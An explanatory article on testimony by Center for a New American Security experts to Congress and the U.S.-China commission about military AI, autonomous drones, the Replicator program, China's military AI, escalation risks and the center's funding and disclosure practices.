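# Testimony to Congress on Military AI and AI Safety by Experts of the Center for a New American Security

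## What CNAS testimony is and who gives it

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on defense and national security. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in 2007. According to CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it is a nonprofit with 45 to 50 full-time employees, seven research programs and an operating budget of $13.6 million in fiscal year 2023. Its people move in and out of government. Flournoy, who chairs the board, is a former under secretary of defense, and Victoria Nuland, chief executive in 2018 and 2019, later took a senior post at the State Department. Richard Fontaine is now chief executive. *Investing in National Security*, a year-end letter to supporters from Fontaine and Flournoy (2025), lists AI, drone warfare and technology competition with China among the subjects on which CNAS deepened its work.

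CNAS experts testify to Congress on military AI and AI safety, and the center publishes their statements in an archive on its website. The AI-related statements mostly cover how fast the US military adopts new technology, what China's armed forces are doing with AI, and how far the United States should restrict money and technology going to Chinese firms.

### How testimony works

Nobody has a right to testify before Congress. *House Committee Hearings* (2015), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes how House committees choose witnesses. Staff look for candidates and often interview them, and then the chair sends a formal invitation that states the hearing's purpose and may limit speaking time. The minority party usually arranges informally for its own witnesses, and House rules entitle it to at least one day of them if a majority of its committee members ask. Some committees try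 to hear every reasonable view, while others invite only witnesses who hold a particular one. If a witness's recommendation later appears in a bill, members may well have favored it before they invited the witness, so an invitation is weak evidence of influence.

The witness first submits a written statement. According to a guide from the Congressional Research Service, it is usually due 24 to 48 hours before the hearing, which gives staff time to summarize it and draft questions. At the hearing, the witness gives only a short spoken version. Each member may then question each witness for five minutes. Members can send further questions after the hearing, and the committee may print the written answers with the transcript.

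In January 2018, for example, Paul Scharre of CNAS testified before a House Armed Services subcommittee beside Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation and William Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019), contains Scharre's spoken remarks and a longer written statement with 29 endnotes. No member sent questions afterwards. CNAS's archive presents the prepared texts, so a reader who relies on it misses the part of a hearing in which members can challenge witnesses.

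House witnesses from outside government must also disclose some of their funding. The rule, as given in the *Rules of the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2025), calls for a curriculum vitae and the amount and source of any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing. It covers the witness and any organization the witness represents, for the current calendar year and the two before it. A House disclosure form quotes a version that covers the past 36 months instead. The committee must post the disclosure within a day of the witness's appearance. The House added the requirement to disclose foreign payments in 2015, after a newspaper investigation made lawmakers worry that think tanks might be promoting their foreign funders' agendas, according to *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* by the watchdog group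 POGO.

Scharre's form from 2018, for example, listed CNAS's federal and foreign funding for 2017. The federal items included a $594,214 subcontract with the defense contractor Science Applications International Corporation for support on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and payments from the Air Force, Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard for officers who served as senior fellows at the center. The foreign payers included France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and Taiwan's representative office in Washington, which paid $210,000. Taiwan's payment is relevant because the hearing was about China.

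On the form in the same file, Scharre ticked the box for a witness representing an organization and named CNAS. But his written statement carries CNAS's notice that its publications reflect only their authors' views. The form offers just two choices, individual or representative, and neither fits an employee of a think tank with no official positions very well.

The rule does not cover gifts from companies, foundations or private individuals, and it applies only in the House. *Preserving U.S. Military Advantage Amid Rapid Technological Change* (Scharre, 2024), a statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, includes a curriculum vitae and CNAS's independence policy but no list of contracts.

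### Congressional committees and the USCC

CNAS counts testimony to both House and Senate committees and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) as congressional testimony. Congress created the USCC in October 2000 to report each year on how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security, and to recommend laws and other action.

A USCC hearing looks much like a committee hearing. The USCC's *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023) lists ten witnesses on three panels for the hearing on April 13, 2023, which took place in a Senate office building. But the questioners are commissioners appointed by congressional leaders, and they cannot pass or amend a bill. Members of the armed services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy, so a member who likes a witness's idea can put it into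 a draft within months. An idea offered to the USCC must first be included in the commission's recommendations, and then a legislator must sponsor it.

Testimony to the USCC therefore influences law less directly than testimony to Congress, though CNAS experts also use ideas from one venue in the other. The first endnote of Scharre's 2024 Senate statement cites testimony that his colleague Elsa Kania gave to the USCC in 2019.

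### The witnesses and their statements

Scharre is the most frequent of these witnesses. He served in the Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion, with tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, and then worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013. There, according to CNAS's profile *Paul Scharre*, he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. He is now CNAS's executive vice president and has written two books on AI and war.

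The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," without specifying what level is appropriate. Senior Pentagon officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development starts and again before the military fields them. Some types are exempt, such as human-supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. Scharre helped write this policy, so when he testifies about autonomous weapons, he knows the Pentagon's reasoning firsthand, but he may also be more comfortable with its approach than an outsider would be.

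Scharre has testified for CNAS since at least November 2015, when he described to the Senate Armed Services Committee how militaries compete through innovation and countermeasure (Scharre 2015, *Future of Warfare*). In March 2017 he told one of the committee's subcommittees that the United States had fallen behind in adapting to Russia and China (Scharre 2017, *Future of All Arms Warfare in the 21st Century*). Both statements are about warfare in general, so the table below omits them and begins with the two he gave to the House in January 2018. The second, listed in the archive as CNAS's *Readying the U.S. Military for Future Warfare* (2018), opens with a simulated Chinese missile strike that destroys more than 200 aircraft on the ground.

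*Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (Scharre, October 2023) assessed Replicator, a Pentagon initiative announced that year to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. "Attritable" means cheap enough to lose in combat and replace.

Kania, an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, studies how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses new technology. She testified to the USCC in June 2019 and again in April 2023. Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI, also lists the 2019 hearing among his own appearances. At least seven of the 29 endnotes in her colleague Scharre's statement of January 9, 2018 cite her, two of them for an unpublished manuscript, so the two are not independent sources where they agree about China.

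Emily Kilcrease, who directs CNAS's Energy, Economics and Security Program, sat on the last panel of the April 2023 hearing. Her statement, archived as CNAS's *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), is about government screening of investment into and out of sensitive technology firms. In it, she thanks Martijn Rasser, who testified on the same panel for the company Datenna, for his collaboration.

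Jacob Stokes, a senior fellow in the Indo-Pacific Security Program, spoke to the USCC in February 2024. The USCC's biographical note *Jacob Stokes* shows that he had previously worked on the commission's staff, for Joe Biden when he was vice president, and for Senator Amy Klobuchar. He had also co-written an earlier CNAS report on managing the risks of military AI between the United States and China.

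| Date | Witness | Body | Title | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 9, 2018 | Paul Scharre | House Armed Services subcommittee | *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (title of the hearing) | China's progress in AI, genomics and quantum computing |
| January 30, 2018 | Paul Scharre | House Armed Services Committee | *Readying the U.S. Military for Future Warfare* | Why US forces are not ready for current threats |
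| June 7, 2019 | Elsa Kania | USCC | *Chinese Military Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* | The PLA's work on AI |
| April 13, 2023 | Elsa Kania | USCC | *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (title of the hearing) | China's defense modernization and research system |
| April 13, 2023 | Emily Kilcrease | USCC | *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* | Screening investment in both directions |
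| October 19, 2023 | Paul Scharre | House Armed Services subcommittee | *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* | Whether Replicator can work |
| February 2024 | Jacob Stokes | USCC | Statement on China's military AI | Military AI and the risks of US-China rivalry |
| March 12, 2024 | Paul Scharre | Senate Armed Services Committee | *Preserving U.S. Military Advantage Amid Rapid Technological Change* | Faster military use of commercial technology |

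The table is probably incomplete. The USCC's biographical note *Paul Scharre* points to his first appearance before the commission but does not give the date or name the hearing. A general web search found no AI testimony by CNAS staff from 2025 or 2026, but it did not cover the committees' own websites, which may well have later statements.

In *AI and the American Dream*, David Feith (2026) urged the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, 2026 to strengthen export controls, the rules that require a government license to sell goods such as advanced AI chips to certain countries or buyers. He did so as a senior fellow of the Hudson Institute, a different think tank, so his statement does not count as CNAS testimony, even though CNAS lists articles by him on its site and his subject is close to Kilcrease's.

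### Independence, donors and the critics

Scharre's 2024 statement and the archive copy of Kilcrease's both end with a notice that the testimony "reflects the personal views of the author alone." CNAS takes no institutional positions, does not lobby, and names its donors on its website every year. CNAS says on its funding page that it accepts gifts only on the written condition that it keeps full control over content. It generally refuses anonymous money but makes exceptions for some individuals.

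CNAS says that it does no lobbying, but US lobbying law does not count testimony before a congressional committee as lobbying. A CNAS witness can ask Congress to pass a particular measure without making that statement false. CNAS also tells prospective corporate partners that they will have access to its experts and "shape strategic policy conversations." Companies therefore pay to take part in these conversations, although CNAS can still keep editorial control over its publications.

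CNAS takes money from individuals, foundations, companies and governments. The fullest account of its corporate funding is a critical article, Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021). Its writer had co-written a report on the center for the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. The two researchers identified 29 defense companies that had given to CNAS, of which the aircraft maker Northrop Grumman gave by far the most. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, banks and oil companies had also contributed. The article also cites a review of 50 large US think tanks, which found that CNAS received the most money from defense contractors between 2014 and 2019. InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups and their funders, records a $25,000 grant in 2022 from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt.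 CNAS described the grant as general support for its research.

The critics mainly object that individual CNAS documents don't disclose relevant funding. One CNAS paper recommended that the military spend tens of billions of dollars on additional B-21 bombers, which Northrop Grumman builds, and did not mention the company's gifts. The critics also cite a 2015 CNAS report that argued for lifting the US ban on crude oil exports, and Flournoy's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee two months later, which made the same case. BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell were all funding the center at the time. According to the article, CNAS did not disclose this in either the report or the testimony. Even the House disclosure rule would not have required it to, because the money came from companies.

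CNAS's spokesperson, Cole Stevens, replied that the center takes no institutional positions and "rigorously adheres to" its independence policy, and pointed to its online donor list. That answers the charge that CNAS hides its donors, but not the complaint that readers of a single paper or statement have to look them up. The critics show that CNAS's recommendations often coincide with its donors' interests, but not that money changed a conclusion. Responsible Statecraft leaves open whether companies fund CNAS because they already agree with it.

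None of the article's examples concerns AI, but the same check is worth making on the AI statements. In March 2024 Scharre urged the Pentagon to bring in more commercial technology, a policy Amazon, Google and Microsoft could expect to benefit from. His statement links to CNAS's list of supporters but doesn't name any of them. His argument may still be right, and should be judged on its evidence.

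The Defense Department is a former funder of CNAS, as the 2018 disclosure shows. In 2026, the department announced that it would limit institutional ties with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*.

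## The case for cheap autonomous systems and faster buying

Scharre's four statements to Congress between January 2018 and March 2024 together make one argument. American ships and aircraft keep getting more expensive, so the military can afford fewer of them, and a war with China would use them up quickly. Cheap autonomous systems could make up the shortfall, but the Pentagon buys equipment too slowly to get them in time. In 2018 he talked mostly about slow buying and Chinese technology. He made the case for large numbers of cheap drones in October 2023, and in March 2024 he added an argument about commercial research.

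### Rising costs and a shrinking force

Scharre's statement of January 30, 2018 for CNAS has the best figures on cost. From 2001 to 2008, the Navy's base budget grew 22 percent after inflation and the Air Force's grew 27 percent, while the number of combat ships fell 10 percent and the number of combat aircraft fell 20 percent. The budget therefore rose about 36 percent per ship and 59 percent per aircraft. Those budgets also pay for people, fuel and repairs, so this isn't the price of a ship or a plane, but it does support his narrower point that a lack of money had not caused the problem. He added that the Army spent over $18 billion on Future Combat Systems, a modernization program, and had little to show for it.

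By 2023 Scharre was calling this a "death spiral." He did not spell out the steps, but they are easy to infer. When a military owns only a few expensive aircraft, it can't risk losing any, so it asks for better protection on the next model. That raises the price, so the military buys even fewer. Scharre warned that the same habit could ruin a cheap drone, because the Pentagon's instinct is to add requirements and make a system harder to destroy.

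### Why a war with China would need numbers

Scharre opens the January 30 statement with his most dramatic evidence, a simulated missile strike. The missiles cratered every runway at US air bases in Japan, destroyed the aircraft on the ground, and hit almost every US ship in port there. His colleagues at CNAS ran the simulation, which is probably the one in *First Strike*, a 2017 report by Thomas Shugart and Javier Gonzalez that he lists as further reading. He said other analysts had reached similar conclusions about the declining US ability to fight in the region.

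But a strike like that supports the case for long range at least as much as the case for large numbers. If missiles can wreck nearby bases, the obvious answer is to fly from farther away, which is mainly what Scharre recommended in 2018. He wanted the B-21 bomber bought as fast as the factory could build it, more submarines, and stealthy uncrewed aircraft that could hunt for missile launchers. Swarms of small drones were one item on a long list. When a member asked whether 100 B-21s would be enough, the CNAS witness said he couldn't imagine that they would be. The critics' complaint about CNAS's donors also involves the B-21.

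He also seems to have changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, on mass production. On January 9, 2018, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, he said that "steel and iron" had won World War II and that "that is not the era we are in today." In 2023 he held up the same war as a model, saying that at the height of production Allied factories produced over 3.5 times as many tanks and airplanes as the Axis. The two remarks are not flatly contradictory, since in 2018 he was criticizing services that measure their strength in aircraft carriers and fighters, and in 2023 he was talking about cheap machines.

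In his 2023 statement, Scharre cited an estimate by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. Ukraine could keep fighting because it replaced them with cheap commercial models. Ukrainian defenders often didn't shoot down Russia's Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone because, at around $100,000, it was too cheap to justify using a scarce missile. Scharre also said that casualties on the Ukrainian scale would leave the US Army unable to fight within months.

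This is good evidence that cheap drones are useful in large numbers, but weaker evidence that autonomous ones are. The drones in his 2023 statement find targets for artillery and keep watch over troops, and he doesn't say that they do so without a human operator. He didn't mention until 2024 that drones in Ukraine were increasingly using AI to identify objects. He wanted cheap systems in addition to carriers and stealth bombers, not in place of them.

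### Disagreement at the Replicator hearing

Two other witnesses testified with Scharre at the October 2023 hearing on Replicator, and neither shared his confidence. Their exchanges are in the hearing record, the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024).

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute thought the program was "aiming at the wrong problem." A war over Taiwan would take place next to China, which could deploy targets more cheaply than the United States could hit them, so trying to match China's numbers would fail. Clark wanted uncrewed systems that commanders could combine in unexpected ways, so that China could not plan for them. This would require software to connect machines from different makers to each other and to existing forces, and he doubted that the Pentagon was organized to do that. Clark also read the Ukrainian evidence differently, crediting Ukraine's success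 to how its troops organized and used their drones. He thought "just throwing a bunch of, you know, mass at the wall" would not have worked.

Scharre agreed with part of this. He said learning how to use a new technology is one of the hardest steps, and he wanted troops and developers to work closely together as they experimented. But he treated this as something Replicator needed to succeed, while Clark saw it as a reason to change the goal. I think Clark has the better argument, but the record can't settle the matter because nobody has fought the war in question.

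William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute liked the idea of thousands of cheap drones but said the odds were "pretty much stacked against success." One problem was that much of the supply chain, according to drone makers he had spoken to, was neither American nor allied. Scharre made the same point, describing a drone as in many ways a flying smartphone whose components come through China, the country the plan is meant to outproduce.

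The witnesses also disagreed about where Replicator's funding should come from. The Pentagon had said that the program needed no new money, and the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, feared that it would take funds from long-range missiles. Clark would have accepted giving up a few missiles. Scharre opposed that and suggested cutting ground forces and short-range aircraft instead.

### Why the Pentagon buys slowly

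Scharre told Congress in 2023 that a major weapons program takes an average of 11 years to go from its formal start to first use, a figure from the Government Accountability Office. He compared this with the six years in which the United States mobilized for World War II and fought it. Greenwalt said that winning approval and funding before a program can start takes almost eight more years, which brings the total closer to 20.

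The comparison is a little unfair because the 11-year average covers major programs. Scharre told the House Armed Services Committee in 2018 that a slow, careful process is about right for an aircraft carrier that will serve for 50 years, but he complained that the Pentagon applies much the same process to technology that changes every few months.

In his January 30 statement for CNAS, Scharre described how urgent requests for mine-resistant trucks from combat units in Iraq sat in the Pentagon for two years, until Defense Secretary Robert Gates stepped in. He estimated that the delay led to hundreds and possibly thousands of deaths. Gates and other leaders got equipment to the troops by setting up special organizations outside the normal system, one for roadside bombs, another for the trucks, and another for surveillance aircraft. Scharre saw these organizations, which people often cite as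 successes, as a sign of failure, because each new need required a new one.

He gave two further reasons for the delay. Existing programs have defenders in the Pentagon, in industry and in Congress, while a new program has no factory and no jobs in anyone's district. The services also resist machines that threaten their idea of combat. In a 2006 review, the Pentagon told the Navy to develop a long-range uncrewed aircraft for its carriers. By 2018 the Navy had flown a demonstration model, the X-47B, but was planning to buy only an uncrewed tanker.

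Some obstacles are outside the Pentagon. In 2023 Scharre pointed to JEDI, a $10 billion cloud computing contract that the department dropped after protests and lawsuits from companies delayed it for three and a half years. Small contracts rarely attract such challenges, so a special unit that buys a few hundred drones quickly has not shown that it can buy tens of thousands.

### What Replicator delivered

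Scharre had high hopes for Replicator, but also reservations. He called it necessary and said it could give the Pentagon and industry the "muscle memory" to move fast. He also said the department should have started a decade earlier and had often struggled to do anything quickly on a large scale. In March 2024 he described the program as a "crucial test" of whether the Pentagon could do so.

The Pentagon failed that test. When the 24 months ran out in August 2025, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds, not the thousands. Even the original goal was modest by Ukrainian standards. At the rate Ukraine lost drones in 2023, 5,000 would have lasted about two weeks. Representative Seth Moulton asked when Replicator would match Ukraine, and Scharre answered, in the House Armed Services Committee record, "certainly not on any timeline that we're currently on."

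The Pentagon then moved the work to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and sought money for it in the 2027 budget request, so it has not given up on the idea. But Scharre criticized this pattern in 2018, when he complained that leaders kept building special organizations because the ordinary system was too slow. The shortfall supports that criticism more than it supports his hope that Replicator would fix the problem.

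It says less about whether cheap autonomous systems would win a war. Clark's objection would stand even if every drone had arrived on time.

### The research and computing figures

In 2024 Scharre said the Pentagon should look to commercial companies because its share of the world's research and development spending had fallen from 36 percent in 1960 to 3 percent. Even if it doubled or even tripled its research budget, he said, 90 percent of innovation would still happen outside the defense sector.

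The arithmetic is correct. Suppose the world spends $100 on research, of which the Pentagon spends $3. If the Pentagon triples its spending to $9 and all other spending stays the same, the total rises to $106. The Pentagon then accounts for about 8.5 percent of it, and more than 91 percent still comes from elsewhere.

His explanation for the decline is incomplete. He attributed it to the federal government's share of American research falling from two-thirds to less than a quarter, and America's share of world research falling from nearly 70 percent to 30 percent. Together, those changes would shrink the Pentagon's share by a factor of a little over six, but it fell by a factor of 12, from 36 percent to 3 percent. Most of the difference must come from defense taking a smaller part of federal research than it did in 1960. Congress could reverse that change, though it would not alter his conclusion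 much.

A share of all research is also a crude measure of what the military needs, because much commercial research has no military use and some military technology has no commercial market. Scharre of CNAS acknowledged the second point in 2018, when he told the House, "Google is not going to go build a hypersonic weapon." His advice to buy from commercial companies works best for software, computing and small drones.

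The computing figures are less reliable. To show how fast AI was moving, he told the Senate that the computing used to train leading AI systems had grown ten billionfold since 2010 and was doubling every six months. At that rate, computing would have doubled 28 times from 2010 to 2024 and grown about 270 millionfold, roughly one thirty-seventh of the growth he cited. To grow ten billionfold in 14 years, it would have had to double about every five months.

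His source, the 2022 paper *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, did find a doubling time of about six months. It also found that around late 2015 companies began to train a new class of very large models, with 10 to 100 times the computing of other systems. That jump could explain the gap between the numbers if Scharre compared an ordinary system from 2010 with one of the very large models of 2024, but he did not say which systems he had in mind.

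The error, if it is one, does little harm to his point, since 270 millionfold is still far beyond anything in shipbuilding. His comparison with weapons is more misleading. He said missiles are not ten billion times faster than in 2010, and stealth aircraft are not ten billion times stealthier. But speed and stealth measure performance, while computing is an input to an AI system, which companies increased partly by spending more money. Training an AI system with ten billion times the computing does not make it ten billion times better at recognizing a tank.

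### Human control, testing and accidents

Scharre told Congress very little about the dangers of autonomous weapons, though his role in Directive 3000.09 made him an obvious person to ask. His written statements of 2023 and 2024 barely mention human control or accidents, and in the three House hearings he did not discuss how an autonomous weapon might attack the wrong target.

He came closest on January 9, 2018. In the House Armed Services Committee transcript, he says that the most advanced AI systems have "a lot of safety and control and vulnerability problems," and the government has to keep these in mind when it uses them for national security. His example was airport security, where someone might trick the software that scans luggage and get a bomb through. He was warning about deliberate attack more than accidents, and he did not apply the warning to weapons.

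At the same hearing, Representative James Langevin asked Scharre how existing policy on autonomous weapons affected investment. Scharre replied that the Pentagon had separate policies for a few technologies but no general process for new ones, and that the biggest gap was in human enhancement, such as drugs that improve soldiers' performance. He did not say that the rules on autonomous weapons were holding the military back or that they were too weak. Later Langevin brought up Elon Musk's fear that AI threatens human existence and asked how the United States could lead on ethics and international rules. The question had several parts, and Scharre answered the one about competitiveness by discussing science education and immigration.

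On January 30 a member asked whether the Pentagon was too afraid of risk, and all three witnesses said yes. The CNAS witness complained that the F-35 fighter program employs many people to check other people's work, which adds to the costs they are supposed to control. He wanted Congress to tolerate demonstrations that fail. Jim Thomas of the Telemus Group, a consultancy, blamed testing in particular. He said industry can build a prototype in months but takes years to turn it into a fully tested product, and nobody asked what problems that testing finds.

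Scharre was more careful on one point in his written statement for that hearing. He advised the Pentagon not to buy a major new weapon until its technology was mature, and to keep experiments separate from purchases. This advice is partly a safety measure, although he offered it as a way to save time.

One question at the Replicator hearing was about technology companies that refuse military work on ethical grounds. It was Clark who raised human control. He said the Pentagon's new rules on autonomous weapons would force Replicator to build complicated command systems so that operators had a chance to decide whether a machine used lethal force, a task he called "not trivial." Scharre answered that companies' refusals had been "more noise than substance" and that many companies were eager to help.

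After the hearing, Representative Richard McCormick asked Clark and Greenwalt in writing whether the Pentagon could fully test thousands of drones within two years. In the House Armed Services Committee record, Clark said yes but called testing possibly the biggest challenge for Replicator, because troops would keep changing how they used the machines, making it difficult to test every combination realistically. He proposed running most tests in computer simulations and using live tests to check the simulations.

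In a March 2026 essay, Scharre returned to a question Langevin had asked him eight years earlier and argued that bureaucracy, not ethics policy, slows the military's adoption of AI. His testimony fits this argument well. The trucks for Iraq, the cloud contract and the Navy's missing strike aircraft all ran into trouble over procedure, lawsuits or service culture, and he never blamed an ethics rule for a delay. If he is right, the Pentagon would gain little speed by loosening its policy on autonomous weapons. Clark's remark about command systems suggests that the policy does impose some burden, but he treated it as an engineering job rather than a reason to drop the rules.

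Human Rights Watch rejects the policy from the other side. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), it called for an international treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such weapons could not reliably tell civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack would do too much harm to civilians, and that they would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from firing. It also argued that when a machine killed unlawfully, it might be impossible to hold anyone responsible. Better software could in time answer the first objection but not the last, which Scharre's testimony about speed does not answer either.

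The disagreement matters for armed drones that pick their own targets, but not for everything Replicator was meant to buy. Greenwalt's description of the program also included sensors, communications relays and decoys, and a decoy that steers itself is not an autonomous weapon. Large numbers of armed drones make the problem harder. One person can think about one strike, but with hundreds of drones in the air, most of the human judgment has to come earlier, when commanders decide where to send them and what they may attack.

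Commanders can only make that decision well if they know how the drones will behave, which they learn from testing. The distinction between bureaucracy and ethics policy is weak here because testing belongs to both. The Pentagon could leave Directive 3000.09 unchanged and still weaken human control by cutting the tests that Thomas complained about.

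## China's military AI, its risks, and limits on chips and investment

Scharre argued for cheap drones because of what China could do in a war. His colleagues Kania, in June 2019, and Stokes, in February 2024, told the USCC what the PLA was doing with AI. Stokes cites Kania's statement for its detailed account of Chinese research and experiments. Deployment is harder to follow than research, and Kania wrote for Brookings in 2020 that analysts could not tell with high confidence whether, or to what extent, the PLA had fielded more autonomous weapons.

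Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, faced the same problem four years later. He warned that China keeps its military uses of AI secret and that much of the technology is software, which is hard to spot in satellite images.

### What the PLA wants from AI

China's leaders divide military modernization into three stages. Mechanization means buying modern ships, aircraft and vehicles. Informatization means linking them to networks such as GPS. Intelligentization means adding AI, along with quantum computing, big data and other new technologies. According to Stokes, China set a goal in 2020 of speeding up all three together by 2027 instead of finishing one before starting the next.

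American forces get much of their power from sharing data, so a ship may depend on a distant satellite link or supply system. The PLA would rather attack those connections than fight ship against ship, a concept it calls "multidomain precision warfare." AI is central to the concept because the PLA would have to find the weak links in large amounts of sensor data during a battle. If Stokes is right about this, Clark's idea for Replicator, which relies on software that connects drones from many makers, would give the PLA more links to attack. Clark did not discuss this drawback at the hearing.

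For evidence of what the PLA was actually buying, Stokes turned to researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who had studied 343 PLA equipment contracts. They found seven main areas of AI investment:

- intelligent and autonomous vehicles
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
- predictive maintenance and logistics
- information and electronic warfare
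- simulation and training
- command and control
- automated target recognition

The contracts are better evidence than speeches, but they show what the PLA wanted, not whether the technology works. The study also dates from 2021, before the current generation of AI models.

Stokes expected AI to enter Chinese command systems at three levels. The PLA would begin by using AI for cyberattacks on an enemy's communications and command systems, a use for which the technology was already fairly mature. It would then use AI to steer drones and swarms, assign scarce artillery and draft battle plans. A news report from April 2023 had shown the PLA testing AI for artillery targeting. Strategic and political decisions would come last. Stokes thought China's leaders would hesitate to use AI for these decisions for some time, because the technology was immature and the Communist Party insists on tight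 control, above all of nuclear weapons.

### What China has fielded

Stokes told the commission that the PLA had plenty of lethal weapons, but that none of them "appears to have meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI." He noted that China was the world's largest exporter of military drones and that its companies flew impressive swarms. But a pilot on the ground may be steering a drone by remote control, so the size of the drone fleet indicates little about autonomy. China's official policy on lethal autonomous weapons was ambiguous enough to let it build them later.

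*China's AI Arsenal* (2026) reports that at its Victory Day parade in September 2025, China presented uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft as core parts of its future force. When Stokes testified, he described a jet of this kind, the FH-97A, as still in development. The parade is good evidence that China is serious about uncrewed weapons, but it shows little about what they can do without an operator, since spectators could not inspect the software. His caution about autonomy therefore still seems right, though less certainly than in 2024.

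### Why the PLA might fall short

The PLA may fall short despite its money and ambition. In earlier decades it could copy or steal technology from more advanced militaries, but intelligentization requires it to invent weapons and ways of using them that nobody has tried. Stokes also pointed to a shortage of skilled people, corruption, rivalry between services, and the rising cost of maintaining ships and aircraft that were new ten years ago. As his main example of rivalry, he worried that the Strategic Support Force, which controlled most of the PLA's AI work, would not share it. That example is out of date because China dissolved the force in April 2024.

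Political control could discourage or encourage the PLA's use of AI. In the hearing transcript, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), Stokes describes a mid-level officer with a political commissar beside him. The officer may prefer not to use AI, because it sometimes fails in unexpected ways and he would have to answer for the failure. But China's top leaders distrust their officers and might like a machine that carries out Beijing's orders without relying on them. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation, who sat on the same panel, feared that Xi Jinping would be offered a "magical AI system", decide it couldn't be worse than his generals, and adopt it despite the PLA's reluctance.

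A separate CSET paper collects Chinese defense experts' own accounts of what is holding back military AI, a perspective often missing from American assessments. The paper also warns that it is hard to establish how far either country's military has progressed with AI, let alone compare the two.

### How military AI could lead to war

Stokes listed six kinds of risk. Five also appear in *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), a CNAS report he co-wrote, and his statement adds a separate heading for nuclear weapons.

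He thought the most likely risk was a gradual shift in the military balance. AI could help the PLA maintain equipment, move supplies and train troops more cheaply, and many small gains might add up to an advantage over the United States, which he expected would raise the danger of war. This is more an argument for staying ahead of China than an argument about safety, and a Chinese analyst could make the same argument about American gains.

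Drones could cause trouble in several ways. A government might send a drone where it would not send a pilot, because nobody on its own side would die. The other government might take a drone's maneuver as a deliberate provocation. A drone might also malfunction. Stokes said that Chinese writers recognize such dangers, as do experts he had spoken to in China. He explained that China sometimes wants a crisis, but "at a time and place of their choosing," so it has its own reasons to avoid a weapon that might start one by accident.

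AI could also cause leaders to make bad decisions by leaving them less time, giving them wrong information, or helping an enemy flood their debates with disinformation. Better surveillance might bring new tools, such as some balloons, into areas where countries have few agreed rules. Stokes worried about "use or lose" pressure in command systems. If each side thinks the other's AI could soon cut its communications, each has a reason to attack while it can still give orders.

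The nuclear risk is similar. Submarines and mobile missile launchers deter an attack because an enemy can't find them all. AI that analyzes data from many sensors might one day find them, and a country that fears losing its missiles has reason to build more or to fire them early. In 2024, Stokes called this theoretical but possible in the medium term. He added that Chinese experts already fear the United States will use AI this way against China, which may be one reason China is expanding its arsenal.

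He advised Washington to constrain China's military AI, improve America's own, build international rules, talk to China about the risks, and gather better intelligence. American progress in AI surveillance might help deter China, but by his own account it could also frighten China into building more nuclear weapons. He did not address this tension. The CNAS report leaned further toward diplomacy. Five of its nine recommendations concern rules, allies or talks, including one to make military AI a pillar of nuclear diplomacy with China.

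Stokes had modest hopes for the talks. He suggested ranking military uses of AI by risk, exchanging some information on how each side tests its systems, and agreeing to keep humans involved in any action related to nuclear weapons. An arms control treaty with verification was "miles, perhaps even decades away," he told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, partly because AI is hard to inspect. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is close to what Stokes proposed. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping its word.

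Testing military AI is difficult in the United States too. Stokes said the Pentagon can assess a system when it is built, but a system that learns may change afterwards, and the department was still working out how to monitor it. This adds to the testing problem that Clark described for Replicator.

### Frontier models and loss of control

Stokes's statement discusses AI safety more fully than any other CNAS testimony, but it is about weapons, intelligence and command. It does not discuss loss of control, the possibility that an AI system might pursue its own aims and resist correction. At the hearing, he mentioned briefly that Chinese experts recognize catastrophic risks from AI in general. Scharre did not address the subject when Langevin raised it in 2018.

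Kilcrease warned about the misuse of general-purpose models in her April 2023 testimony on investment. She said that language models could spread disinformation and speed up cyberattacks, and that large AI models could help design toxins or simulate nuclear tests. She also reported that leading experts had called for a pause in releasing more powerful models, but did not say whether she agreed. She described these models as "rudimentary", which was reasonable at the time but is now badly out of date.

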